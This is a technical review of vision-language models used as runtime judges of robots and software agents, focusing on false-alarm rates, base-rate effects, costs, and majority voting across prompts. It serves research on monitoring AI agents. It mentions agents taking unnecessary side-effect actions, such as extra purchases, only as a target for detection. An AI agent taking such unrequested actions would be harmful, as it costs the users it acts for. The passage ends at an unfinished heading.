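# Reducing false alarms from vision-language models that judge agents at runtime

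## What is a vision-language runtime judge, and what counts as a false alarm?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Engineers have begun to use VLMs as runtime judges, which supervise robots, vehicles and software agents while they work. A program sends the VLM images of what the agent is doing and asks whether the behaviour is unsafe or failing.

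People want runtime judges because an agent's policy, the learned controller that chooses its actions, is now often trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Its behaviour becomes hard to predict when conditions differ from those in the recordings, and having a person watch every robot all day is impractical. But when a judge flags good behaviour as bad, a person has to check the robot or the robot stops unnecessarily.

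*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated task in which two mobile robots with arms have 24 seconds to close a white box by folding in its three lids. An episode is one attempt, from the start to completion or the time limit. The policy controlling the robots succeeded in 91% of episodes when the boxes resembled those it had trained on, and in 41% when the researchers scaled the boxes beyond the training range.

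### What the judge receives and returns

At each query, the judge receives a video of the episode so far, at roughly one frame per second, and a written prompt. The prompt explains the judge's role, describes the task (closing the side lids first, then the back lid, without gripping them) and gives the time elapsed and the time allowed. The judge then generates questions about what the robots and the lids have done, answers them, compares the progress with the time elapsed and ends with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues queried it twice per episode, as half of a monitor they named Sentinel. GPT-4o, one of the VLMs they used, took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is more than half the time allowed for closing the box.

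That final word is a verdict, a yes-or-no answer. Other systems produce a score, a number that ranks cases by how unsafe or failing they look. For example, *D&A* (2026) prompts a VLM to estimate what percentage of the task the robot has completed at each frame, and allows the estimate to fall if the robot undoes its work. Low progress late in an episode suggests failure.

A score becomes a verdict once someone sets a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines this for runtime monitors in general, including VLM judges. The monitor computes a score from everything observed so far, and the alarm time is the first moment the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. If a scoring judge raises alarms too readily, an operator can raise the threshold. With a judge that outputs only "failure", the operator would have to change the prompt or the model.

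### Judging an episode that has not finished

Grading a finished attempt is simpler than judging one at runtime. *FailBench* (2026) tests this simpler task by giving VLMs recordings of robot attempts and asking whether the attempts succeeded, without asking about intermediate progress. A runtime judge has to predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. Twelve seconds into the box task, a recording of two folded side lids and an open back lid could show an episode that is going well or one in which the robots have stalled for good. Agia and colleagues therefore included the elapsed time in the prompt and told the model not to answer "failure" unless the robot was unlikely to finish in the time left.

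A judge can read the scene correctly and still fail to predict the outcome. Of the robot failures that *Body and Soul* (2026) sorts by cause, 3.7% were episodes that reached the step limit while the robot was still making progress. A judge could miss these failures even if it correctly reported progress in every frame.

Monitors can also look better in tests than they would at runtime, because tests can score them on whole episodes. In the simulated trials in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), all 262 failures ran to the time limit, so a score that merely counted elapsed steps separated failed from successful episodes perfectly. That score would be useless at runtime because it identifies a failure only once time has run out. *RESCUE* measures separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one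 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). One monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 over whole episodes to 0.637 over an early window.

### Unsafe and failing are different charges

Agia and colleagues define failure purely as not completing the task. A robot that stands still until time runs out has failed, even if it did no harm. They point out that a policy may also damage the lids while closing the box, which their definition counts as a success. However, their prompt gives acting "incorrectly or unsafely" as an example of failure, so a judge that flags the damaged lids has arguably followed its instructions but is still counted as raising a false alarm.

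Some researchers test for danger separately to avoid confusing it with task failure. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can detect unsafe actions by household robots, whether or not the robot completes the chore. Anyone comparing false-alarm figures should first check whether the labels record unsafe actions or failed tasks.

A false alarm occurs when the judge flags safe behaviour as unsafe or successful behaviour as a failure. In one example from the box task, a judge received only the latest frame instead of a video. It reported that it could not see the lids, inferred that the robots had not folded them and, because time was up, returned "failure", although the lids were closed.

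### Counting alarms

Two rates describe a judge's errors. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe or failing cases on which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe or successful cases on which it raises one. Many papers report the true negative rate instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

An operator looking at an alarm wants to know a third thing, the chance that this alarm is real. That is the judge's precision, and it depends on how common failure is. If a share p of episodes fail, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

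precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

If a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate monitors 1,000 episodes, and 2% of them fail, it detects 18 of the 20 failures. It also raises false alarms on 49 of the 980 successes. The operator receives 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27%, are real.

People who hear "90% detection, 5% false alarms" tend to overestimate how many of the alarms are real, because they ignore how rare failures are. This is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He supposed a small installation with a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all twenty would need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Erbacher (2022),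 in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the cybersecurity field still has no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate entails.

Robots fail more often than log records turn out to be hostile, so a larger share of a judge's alarms will be correct. The box-closing policy failed in 9% of episodes with familiar boxes, and at that rate about 64% of the same hypothetical judge's alarms would be correct. On a test set split evenly between successes and failures, like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used in simulation, 95% would be. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore overstates how precise the judge will be with a competent robot. As the policy improves, the person answering the same judge's alarms will find that a larger share of them are false.

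When 2% of episodes fail, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than detecting more failures does. Perfect detection would raise precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

The rates also need a unit. Axelsson counted per log record. A VLM judge answers once per query, but any alarm during an episode stops the robot, so Agia et al. and Bhardwaj et al. count per episode. They treat a successful episode as free of false alarms only if the monitor raises no alarm throughout. The per-episode rate can be much higher than the per-query rate. If errors on successive queries were independent and each query had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over n queries would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 9.75% for two queries and 64% for twenty. To keep the chance at 5% over a twenty-query episode, the judge could raise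 a false alarm on only about one query in 390.

Assuming that errors are independent is surely too simple, because consecutive queries share most of their frames. A judge that misreads the back lid in one query will probably misread it in the next, and these repeated errors add little to the false-alarm rate per episode. If the judge erred on either every query of an episode or none, that rate would stay at 5% no matter how many queries were made. The true rate per episode therefore has to be measured by counting whole episodes and can't be inferred from a rate per frame or per query.

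When alarms are counted by episode, any alarm in an episode that ends in failure counts as a detection, even if nothing had gone wrong when it sounded. Agia and colleagues accept this because it spares them from deciding exactly when each episode went wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked that moment by hand in their simulated failures, so they could score individual moments as well as whole episodes.

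When an operator in the field stops a robot at every alarm, it is also hard to tell how many of the stops were needless, because nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded. Agia and colleagues therefore let every test episode run to its end, labelled the outcome, and only then ran the detectors over the recordings to see when each would have raised an alarm.

### What a false alarm costs

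The cost depends on what people or machines do in response. Suppose each alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derived the highest false-alarm rate at which this beats leaving the robot alone:

break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × (saving per failed episode ÷ cost per false alarm)

In one of their simulated settings, 13.7% of episodes failed, which makes the first factor 0.159. Their monitor, which counted how long the robot's hand had stayed nearly still, caught 88% of the failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Stopping early saved 0.079 of a reset per failed episode. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, since the robot had to restart a task it would have completed. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen its threshold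 to give 5%. Even an ideal detector that flagged every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3% across the two policies they studied.

These numbers should not be applied unchanged to VLM judges. None of the monitors was a VLM, all the work was in simulation, and the researchers chose how to weight each outcome, counting a typical successful episode as a tenth of a reset. Their model also assumes that failure only wastes time. Where a failing robot could break something or hurt someone, stopping it early is worth far more, so operators can tolerate more false alarms.

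A false alarm can also turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this with text agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. A small language model predicted failure during a run, and an alarm either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. The model's predictions were accurate (AUROC 0.94), but on a question-answering benchmark the interventions still lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best. Intervention helps only when the share of runs that would fail without it exceeds d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that it rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it derails. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so alarms could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without them. It failed 89% of the time, and over the full set of tasks the best statistically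 significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

When alarms go to a person, false ones waste that person's attention. Axelsson believed that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all of them, including the real ones, even with time to check each. He had no measurements to support this, but it is plausible.

A judge that never raises an alarm avoids all these problems. Its false-alarm rate is zero, and if 2% of episodes fail it is right 98% of the time, but it detects no failures. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on new data. A judge that flags every episode detects every failure but is equally useless. Every detector can reach both extremes, as Axelsson notes. Loosening the standard for an alarm raises the false-alarm and detection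 rates together, so a false-alarm rate means little without the detection rate.

Two methods aim to reduce false alarms without simply suppressing all alarms. Prompt ensembling gives the same VLM several prompts about the same case, with different wording or illustrations, and pools the answers so that one misreading is less likely to stop the robot. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from the ranked scores of past episodes with known outcomes, which bounds a chosen error rate as long as new episodes resemble the old ones.

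## How often do these judges raise false alarms, and why?

In 2024 Agia and colleagues tested three leading VLMs as judges of simulated robots. With basic prompts, the models' false-alarm rates ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and whether the judge received a video or a single image. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors helps explain why false alarms occur.

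### How Sentinel's judge reaches a verdict

The judge in Sentinel is an off-the-shelf VLM that Agia and colleagues did not train on their robots. They described each task in detail in the prompt to make clear what counts as finished. In one task, for example, the robot has to push a black chair under a round table in a fairly straight line without letting the chair turn.

Before giving its verdict, the model writes questions about the video, answers them and weighs the robot's progress against the time left. The researchers found that the model described the videos more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when they supplied the questions. The prompt allows only two answers, "ok" and "failure", and instructs the model to use its best judgement if it is unsure. A judge that cannot make out the lids of a box must therefore still choose between letting the robot continue and raising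 an alarm. The program reads only the final word, so any doubt in the written analysis is lost.

Agia and colleagues have Sentinel query the model only twice per episode, though it could do so much more often, because robots stall over many seconds, each query costs money, and a query made soon after the last one would probably get the same answer. Fewer queries also mean fewer chances of a false alarm, but they delay warnings. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o's correct alarms came on average 21 seconds into the 24 allowed. Sentinel leaves urgent failures to a second detector, STAC, which monitors the policy's planned actions for erratic changes.

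### One image or a video

To find out whether the judge needed the whole video, the researchers also ran a version that received only the latest frame, with a nearly identical prompt. They tested both versions on the box-closing task and on a second simulated task, in which two robots have 13 seconds to cover a white box with a black blanket. The policy tends to fail the second task by releasing the blanket before it reaches the box.

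The table combines episodes in familiar and altered conditions. A true negative rate of 0.91 means a false-alarm rate of 9%, and 1.00 is the best possible value in every column.

| Judge and input | Closing the box: true negative rate | Closing the box: detection rate | Covering the box: true negative rate | Covering the box: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one image | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
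| GPT-4o, video | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one image | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one image | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, video | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With one image, GPT-4o flagged every box-closing episode, whether it succeeded or failed. With video, it flagged only 9% of the successes and still detected 77% of the failures. Gemini also improved with video but still flagged almost half of the successes. Claude with video did slightly worse than chance, flagging 65% of the successes and 55% of the failures.

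Even GPT-4o's 9% false-alarm rate is high for a robot that rarely fails. If 9% of episodes fail, as they did with familiar boxes, about 46% of the alarms from a judge with GPT-4o's combined rates would be correct. If 2% fail, about 15% would be correct.

Agia and colleagues' results on the blanket task support less clearly their conclusion that a judge needs video to follow a robot's progress. Claude's false-alarm rate was 18% with one image and 16% with video, while GPT-4o and Gemini flagged nearly every success as a failure with either. This may be because a single late frame shows whether a black blanket covers a white box, whereas white lids folded onto a white box are hard to see unless the judge has seen them open. If so, video helps most when the final scene doesn't reveal the outcome.

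The ranking of the models also reversed between the two tasks. An operator who chose GPT-4o because it judged box closing well, then used it on the blanket task, would have had a judge that flagged 95% of successful episodes. Because false-alarm rates can differ this much between tasks, operators need to measure the rate on their own task before relying on a judge.

### Why the judges flagged successful episodes

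The single-image judge's false alarm on a closed box, which it labeled a "failure" because time was up, was typical. Agia and colleagues attribute the error to missing information, since the model could not identify the lids without having seen them open or seen the robots move. The timing of its alarms suggests that the deadline also played a role. In episodes that did fail, GPT-4o with one image raised its alarm after an average of 23.2 of the 24 seconds.

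Several prompts with detailed questions about the positions of the box and its lids barely changed the results, because the image lacked the necessary information.

The time limit can therefore prevent false alarms early in an episode, when a slow robot still has time to finish. But it can cause them near the deadline, when the judge has a reason to answer "failure" whenever it can't see that the task is complete.

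Video supplies the missing history, but the model can still misread it. GPT-4o and Gemini misinterpreted the videos of the blanket task. On box closing, Claude and Gemini often mistook closed lids for open ones, or did not recognise that the robots had made significant progress. Agia and colleagues find it difficult to explain why the models differed so much on box closing. They suggest that a model may give too much weight to the most recent of a video's 20 or 30 frames, or that the simulated images may have resembled one model's training data more than another's.

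They did not test either explanation, and the results on the blanket task cast some doubt on both. The blanket videos, at one frame per second, were 13 seconds long, about half the length of the box videos, yet GPT-4o raised far more false alarms on them. Both tasks also used simulated images, so the simulated look alone cannot explain why GPT-4o did well on the box task and badly on the blanket task. Its training data may have included more scenes like the box than like the blanket, but outsiders can't check that.

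Rescaling the boxes made the robots fail much more often, but it was probably not a major cause of the judges' false alarms. GPT-4o with video flagged 11% of successes with familiar boxes and 5% with rescaled ones. Gemini's rate rose from 43% to 50%, while Claude's fell from 69% to 60%.

### Ten episodes without a false alarm

In the same study, results were better on recordings of a real robot pushing the chair under the table. GPT-4o with video detected nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successful episodes. Agia and colleagues suggest that real images may be easier for a VLM to interpret than simulated ones.

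Ten episodes are too few to show this. If the true false-alarm rate is F and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in ten successes is (1 − F)¹⁰. This stays above 5% until F reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

With no false alarms in ten successes, the test only rules out false-alarm rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A judge with a true rate of 9%, the same as GPT-4o's in the simulated box task, would raise no false alarms in ten successes 39% of the time. The real images may have been easier to judge, but this result would be unsurprising even if they weren't.

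Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence would take 59 successful episodes with no false alarms. Showing that it is below 1%, roughly the break-even rate in the simulated setting that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied, would take 299. Collecting that many episodes on a real robot is slow, and even one false alarm would mean collecting more.

### Judges of web agents

Larger tests exist for agents that work in a web browser. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs of agents attempting tasks such as shopping online, posting on forums and updating records in workplace software. Experts labelled each run as successful or unsuccessful. Several models then graded the finished runs, so this too tests judging afterwards rather than at runtime.

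Their main judge receives the final page either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of what the page contains. Lù and colleagues treat success as the positive class and report recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. One minus that recall is the false-alarm rate:

| Judge | False-alarm rate with the final screenshot | False-alarm rate with the text outline |
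|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 10.2% |

All four models raised fewer false alarms when they received a text outline of the final page instead of a screenshot. This suggests that some false alarms come from misreading the screenshot or from details it does not show. Adding information did not always help. GPT-4o mini flagged 26.1% of successful runs when it received neither the outline nor the screenshot, 13.9% with the outline alone, and 18.3% with both.

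The judge's design also affects how often it raises false alarms. An earlier design flagged 28.5% of successful runs, while the new one flagged 19.7%. Both used GPT-4o and the final screenshot, so the difference must come from how they presented the run to the model and asked for a verdict.

These judges also made the opposite error, accepting runs that had failed. Of the runs GPT-4o accepted from screenshots, 32% had failed. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest false-alarm rate with screenshots, but 35.5% of the runs it accepted had failed, compared with 30.6% for Claude, which had the highest false-alarm rate of these four. Qwen may therefore raise fewer false alarms partly because it is more lenient.

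Some of the apparent false alarms may also be debatable. When a second expert labelled one agent's runs on one group of tasks, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. If people disagree about one run in ten, even a very good judge will sometimes contradict the label.

VLM judges still raised fewer false alarms than the hand-written rules that normally grade these tasks. The rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, since a rule may not cover every valid way of doing a task.

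#### Flagging harmful actions

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, such as buying several products when the user wanted one. This question is closer to detecting unsafe behaviour than detecting failure. With the final screenshot, GPT-4o mini found 32% of the real cases, and only 6.6% of its flags were correct. With the text outline, it found 71% of the real cases, but still only 7.2% of its flags were correct.

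In the same responses, the model also reported whether the agent had got stuck in a loop. With the screenshot, 92% of those flags were correct, although the model found only 18.5% of the loops. A judge's flags can therefore be reliable for one kind of problem and almost useless for another, even within a single response. Loops may be easier to identify because they appear as repeated actions in the record, whereas deciding that a purchase was unnecessary requires judging what the user wanted. Part of the gap could also come from differences in how common loops and side effects are, because precision falls when the problem is rare.

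### Robot judges in 2025 and 2026

False-alarm rates are harder to extract from newer robot tests, because their main measures often combine false alarms with missed failures. In *Guardian*, for example, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and several other models to compare images from before and after a robot carried out one step of a task, and to say whether the step had succeeded. GPT-4o's accuracy, which counts both kinds of error, was 77% on recordings of a real robot arm running a learned policy.

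That test set is balanced between successes and failures, so accuracy is the average of the detection rate D and the true negative rate, 1 − F. At 77% accuracy this gives

F = D − 0.54

GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was 6% if it detected 60% of the failures, but 36% if it detected 90%. An operator can't tell from accuracy alone which of these was the case.

Accuracy can be even more misleading on an unbalanced set. The single-image GPT-4o judge that flagged every box-closing episode scored 29% accuracy on one of the sets that Agia and colleagues used and 60% on another, because the second set had a higher proportion of failures.

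Pacaud and colleagues also tried GPT-4o with Sentinel's prompt. Its accuracy at checking completed steps stayed at 80% on one set of recordings but fell from 77% to 76% on another and from 79% to 66% on a third. Agia and colleagues had written the prompt for a video of an unfinished episode with a time limit, but in this test the model compared images from before and after a step. A prompt that works well for one kind of judging may reduce accuracy in another.

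### Does fine-tuning the judge help?

Failures are scarce in robot recordings, so Pacaud and colleagues created them. In simulation, they altered the robot's actions so that, for instance, the gripper missed the object. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images of a successful step but changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. They used the resulting 36,000 or so examples, balanced between successes and failures, to fine-tune (further train) an existing VLM with about 8 billion parameters, and named the resulting model Guardian.

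On completed steps, Guardian scored 86%, 77% and 85% on three sets of real-world recordings that it had not trained on, while GPT-4o scored 80%, 77% and 79%. The two models tied on the set where a learned policy controlled the robot. The same training data also improved another model, Cosmos-Reason2, by 1 to 6 percentage points on these sets.

Other fine-tuned judges did much worse. RoboFAC, trained mainly on simulated failures, scored 25% on the set where GPT-4o scored 80%. Specialised training does not guarantee a better judge when the robot, camera or type of failure changes. Balanced training data might also make a model report failure too often when real failures are rare, though the accuracy figures cannot show whether this happened to Guardian.

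These scores come from recorded images. Pacaud and colleagues also connected Guardian to a working robot system, where it checked each plan and each completed step and triggered a new attempt if it found a fault. They report that this raised task success rates in simulation and on a real robot. Guardian ran during episodes, but it judged each step only after the step was over.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adapted RoboMeter, a fine-tuned VLM trained on large numbers of robot recordings, to estimate continuously how much of a task a simulated robot had completed. An alarm sounded if the estimate fell below a limit set from successful episodes. RoboMeter's balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and true negative rate, was 74% with one robot policy and 83% with another. If it detected 90% of the failures, its false-alarm rates would be about 42% and 24%, respectively.

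A much smaller detector performed equally well, reaching 74% and 84%. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed episodes from the same policies, using image features from an existing vision model. Each check took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 109 for RoboMeter. An operator with enough labelled episodes to fine-tune a VLM should therefore also try a simpler detector. The comparison with RoboMeter used recordings of simulated episodes. In separate real-robot trials, the researchers ran their own monitor live but only logged its alarms, and they scored the competing methods afterwards on the recordings.

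### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same task

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It compared Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google DeepMind model from July 2026 that was given a few labelled examples in its prompt, with smaller models fine-tuned on 52 or 100 labelled episodes from the same four tasks. Each model received a short sequence of recent images and estimated which phase of the task the robot was in and whether it was failing.

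The researchers scored the failure estimates by average precision, which averages the precision of the alarms as the threshold moves from strict to loose. A score of 100% means that every failing moment ranks above every healthy one. On 66 new episodes, the results were:

| Judge | 52 labelled episodes | 100 labelled episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, simpler fine-tuning | 30% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning for stable answers | 46% | 61% |
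| RoboMeter, fine-tuning for stable answers | 59% | 68% |
| RoboMonitor | 46% | 72% |

Gemini scored 33% without fine-tuning, and the simpler form of fine-tuning did not beat that score. The more successful form trained the model to answer correctly at every labelled moment in a sequence, and penalised answers that flickered between neighbouring moments or depended on how much earlier video the model saw. RoboMonitor, the researchers' own judge, had also learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, but it ranked failures better than the other models only after training on the larger set of labelled episodes.

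Stable answers matter because one false alarm can interrupt an episode. Ajith and colleagues measured how often a model reported that the robot had changed phase between neighbouring moments when it had not. Gemini did so 17.6% of the time, and RoboMonitor, with 100 labelled episodes, did so 3.2% of the time. A system that uses the phase to choose the robot's next action could act on these errors, even though they were not false failure alarms.

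This is good evidence that fine-tuning improves the ranking of failures on tasks covered in training, but only indirect evidence about false alarms. Average precision depends on how common failures are in the test, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold for these recordings.

They did count false alarms when RoboMonitor ran live, with its alarms triggering recovery actions. It monitored 40 simulated trials of sorting tools and 40 trials in which a real two-armed robot packed reels. It detected 26 of 30 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries. By the calculation used for the chair, and assuming the trials are independent and have the same false-trigger rate, zero false triggers in 80 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% per trial, or up to 7.2% if only the 40 real-robot trials are counted. Both tasks were among the four in the fine-tuning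 data, so the result does not show how often the judge would interrupt a robot on a new task.

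## What does a majority vote over several prompts achieve?

On the blanket task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16% of successful episodes when it judged videos with the basic prompt. To reduce these false alarms, Agia and colleagues wrote two more prompts, gave Claude all three for each episode, and took the majority verdict.

The basic prompt includes only the video of the current episode. The success-video prompt adds a recording of an episode in which the robots covered the box, with an instruction for Claude to look for differences between the two videos. The goal-image prompt adds pictures of the scene at the end of successful episodes, for comparison with the latest frames. None of the prompts needs an example of a failure, so an operator can write them before knowing how the robots will fail.

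| Prompt | True negative rate | Detection rate | False alarms in 44 successes | Misses in 34 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.84 | 0.79 | 7 | 7 |
| Success video | 0.77 | 0.94 | 10 | 2 |
| Goal images | 0.93 | 0.76 | 3 | 8 |
| Majority vote | 0.93 | 0.85 | 3 | 5 |

Agia and colleagues published only the rates, so the counts here are inferred from them. A test with 44 successes and 34 failures matches the rates for every VLM on this task, as well as the overall accuracies and the robots' 56% success rate. A larger test in the same proportions would also match, so anyone relying on the counts should check them against the original data.

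The vote cut the basic prompt's false-alarm rate from 16% to 7%. The goal-image prompt alone also had a 7% rate, with a third of the queries, but its detection rate was 76%, against 85% for the vote. The vote also had the highest accuracy, at 90%, against 86% for the goal-image prompt.

Agia and colleagues credit the ensemble with raising the true negative rate to 93%, and mention prompt ensembling and conformal calibration as ways to lower a VLM's false-alarm rate. That is fair when the ensemble is compared with the basic prompt. But an operator who cared only about false alarms could have added the goal images to a single prompt and skipped the voting. The best argument for voting is that the operator may not know in advance which prompt will do best. The success-video prompt sounds just as sensible, but an operator who picked it would have had a 23% false-alarm rate.

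### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose each of three prompts has a false-alarm rate p and their errors are independent. The vote raises a false alarm if exactly two prompts err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 10%, the vote's rate is 2.8%. When the prompts have different rates a, b and c, the same reasoning gives

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

For the three rates on the blanket task (16%, 23% and 7%), the formula predicts that the vote will have a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. For the detection rates of 79%, 94% and 76%, the same formula predicts that the vote will detect 93% of failures.

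Even when the prompts' errors are independent, a majority vote can do worse than the best prompt alone. If two prompts have false-alarm rates of 16% and 23%, adding them to a third prompt helps only if the third prompt's own rate is above about 5.4%. Below that, the two weaker prompts wrongly outvote the third more often than they correct it.

Voting can also make a bad judge worse. Subtracting p from the formula for equal rates shows how much the vote changes the false-alarm rate:

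p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. GPT-4o flagged 95% of successful episodes on the blanket task. If three prompts each had that rate and erred independently, a majority vote would flag 99.3%. Agia and colleagues likewise expect a vote to help if each prompt is "fairly accurate to begin with". Detection follows the same rule, so if each prompt detects only 40% of failures, the vote detects 35%.

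### Errors that prompts share

The prompts in an ensemble go to the same model with the same video, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A simple model shows what this does to a vote. Suppose that in a share s of successful episodes something misleads every prompt, such as a robot arm that hides the blanket from the camera. In the remaining episodes, each prompt errs independently at rate q. Then

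one prompt's rate = s + (1 − s)q

the vote's rate = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

Suppose one prompt's false-alarm rate is 16% and 5% of episodes mislead every prompt (s). Each prompt's false-alarm rate on the other episodes (q) is then about 11.6%, and a majority vote of three prompts has a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. Without shared errors, the vote's rate would be 6.9%. As long as q is below one half, adding more prompts brings the vote's rate closer to 5% but never below it, because the episodes that mislead every prompt also mislead the vote.

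On the blanket task, the vote's false-alarm rate was 7%, close to the 5.9% predicted for independent errors. In the reconstructed counts, this is three false alarms against an expected 2.6. Detection fell short of the prediction, at 85% instead of 93%, or five missed failures instead of 2.4.

The success-video prompt missed only two failures, so a cause that misled all three prompts cannot explain this gap. The common-cause model could account for a miss rate of at most about 9%, but the vote missed 15% of failures. In at least three of the vote's five misses, the basic and goal-image prompts must both have passed a failure that the success-video prompt caught. The success-video prompt may have done better on those episodes because it is the only one that shows how the robots should move.

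This could also be due to chance. If the errors were independent and occurred at the published rates, the vote would miss five or more of 34 failures about 9% of the time.

The evidence that voting reduced false alarms is also weaker than the drop from 16% to 7% suggests. With three false alarms in 44 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 19%. The vote and the basic prompt judged the same episodes, and their counts differ by four. Even if the vote removed four false alarms and added none, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

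These results come from one simulated task and one model from 2024. Agia and colleagues used the ensemble only on the blanket task because they found it unnecessary elsewhere, so the results don't show what voting does when the basic prompt already works well. The ensemble also requires three times as many queries, and its correct alarms came on average 12 seconds into the 13 allowed, which left almost no time to intervene.

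### Should one vote be enough to stop the agent?

Instead of following the majority, an operator could stop the agent if any prompt answers "failure", or only if all of them do. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set from the Youtu-Agent Team, makes it possible to compare the three rules on the same votes. It contains 272 finished runs by agents operating desktop software, such as spreadsheets and image editors. Human annotators labelled 139 as successes and 133 as failures.

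The team combined three votes from two VLMs, which received screenshots of the run. One vote came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a strict prompt, which asked whether the agent had completed the task and also about redundant steps and the first error. The other two came from GLM-4.5V, one with the strict prompt and one with a lenient prompt that asked only about completion. The rates below come from converting the team's published percentages back into counts.

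| Voter or rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strict prompt | 30.9% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 23.0% | 83.5% |
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 7.2% | 70.7% |
| Alarm if any voter flags the run | 43.2% | 93.2% |
| Alarm if a majority flags it | 13.7% | 79.7% |
| Alarm only if all three flag it | 4.3% | 63.2% |

Requiring more votes reduces both false alarms and detections, much as raising a threshold does. The majority's false-alarm rate was nearly twice that of GLM with the lenient prompt, but its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher. Its accuracy was 83.1%, barely above the lenient prompt's 82.0%. On both this test and the blanket task, the best single voter raised no more false alarms than the majority.

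The choice of rule matters more when failures are rare. If 2% of runs failed, about 11% of the majority vote's alarms would be correct, compared with 17% for GLM with the lenient prompt and 23% for the "all" rule. But the "all" rule would miss more than a third of the failures.

These results show shared errors more clearly than the blanket task does. If the three voters' errors were independent, all three would flag about 0.5% of successes, or less than one of the 139 runs, but all three flagged six. All three also passed nine failures, compared with about one expected under independence. The majority vote had a higher false-alarm rate than the 10.0% expected under independence, and a lower detection rate than the expected 88.6%.

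All the prompts will share some errors because the screenshots lack the necessary information. In one task, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, but nothing on the screen showed the file size, and rewording the prompt cannot supply it. Other errors look more accidental. In another run, GLM first recognised that the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. A second attempt might well avoid such a mistake. When the Youtu-Agent Team sorted 53 of GLM's errors by cause, 36% were reasoning errors, and only one error came from information that the screenshots could not show.

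The team recommends accepting a verdict only when all three voters agree and otherwise giving none. This left 94 of the 272 runs, or 35%, without a verdict. That may be acceptable for the team's purpose of selecting runs to train other agents, since developers can discard the unclear ones. At runtime, though, the agent must either continue or stop, so a split vote has to count as one or the other unless a person decides.

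### Rewording the prompt, repeating it or changing the model

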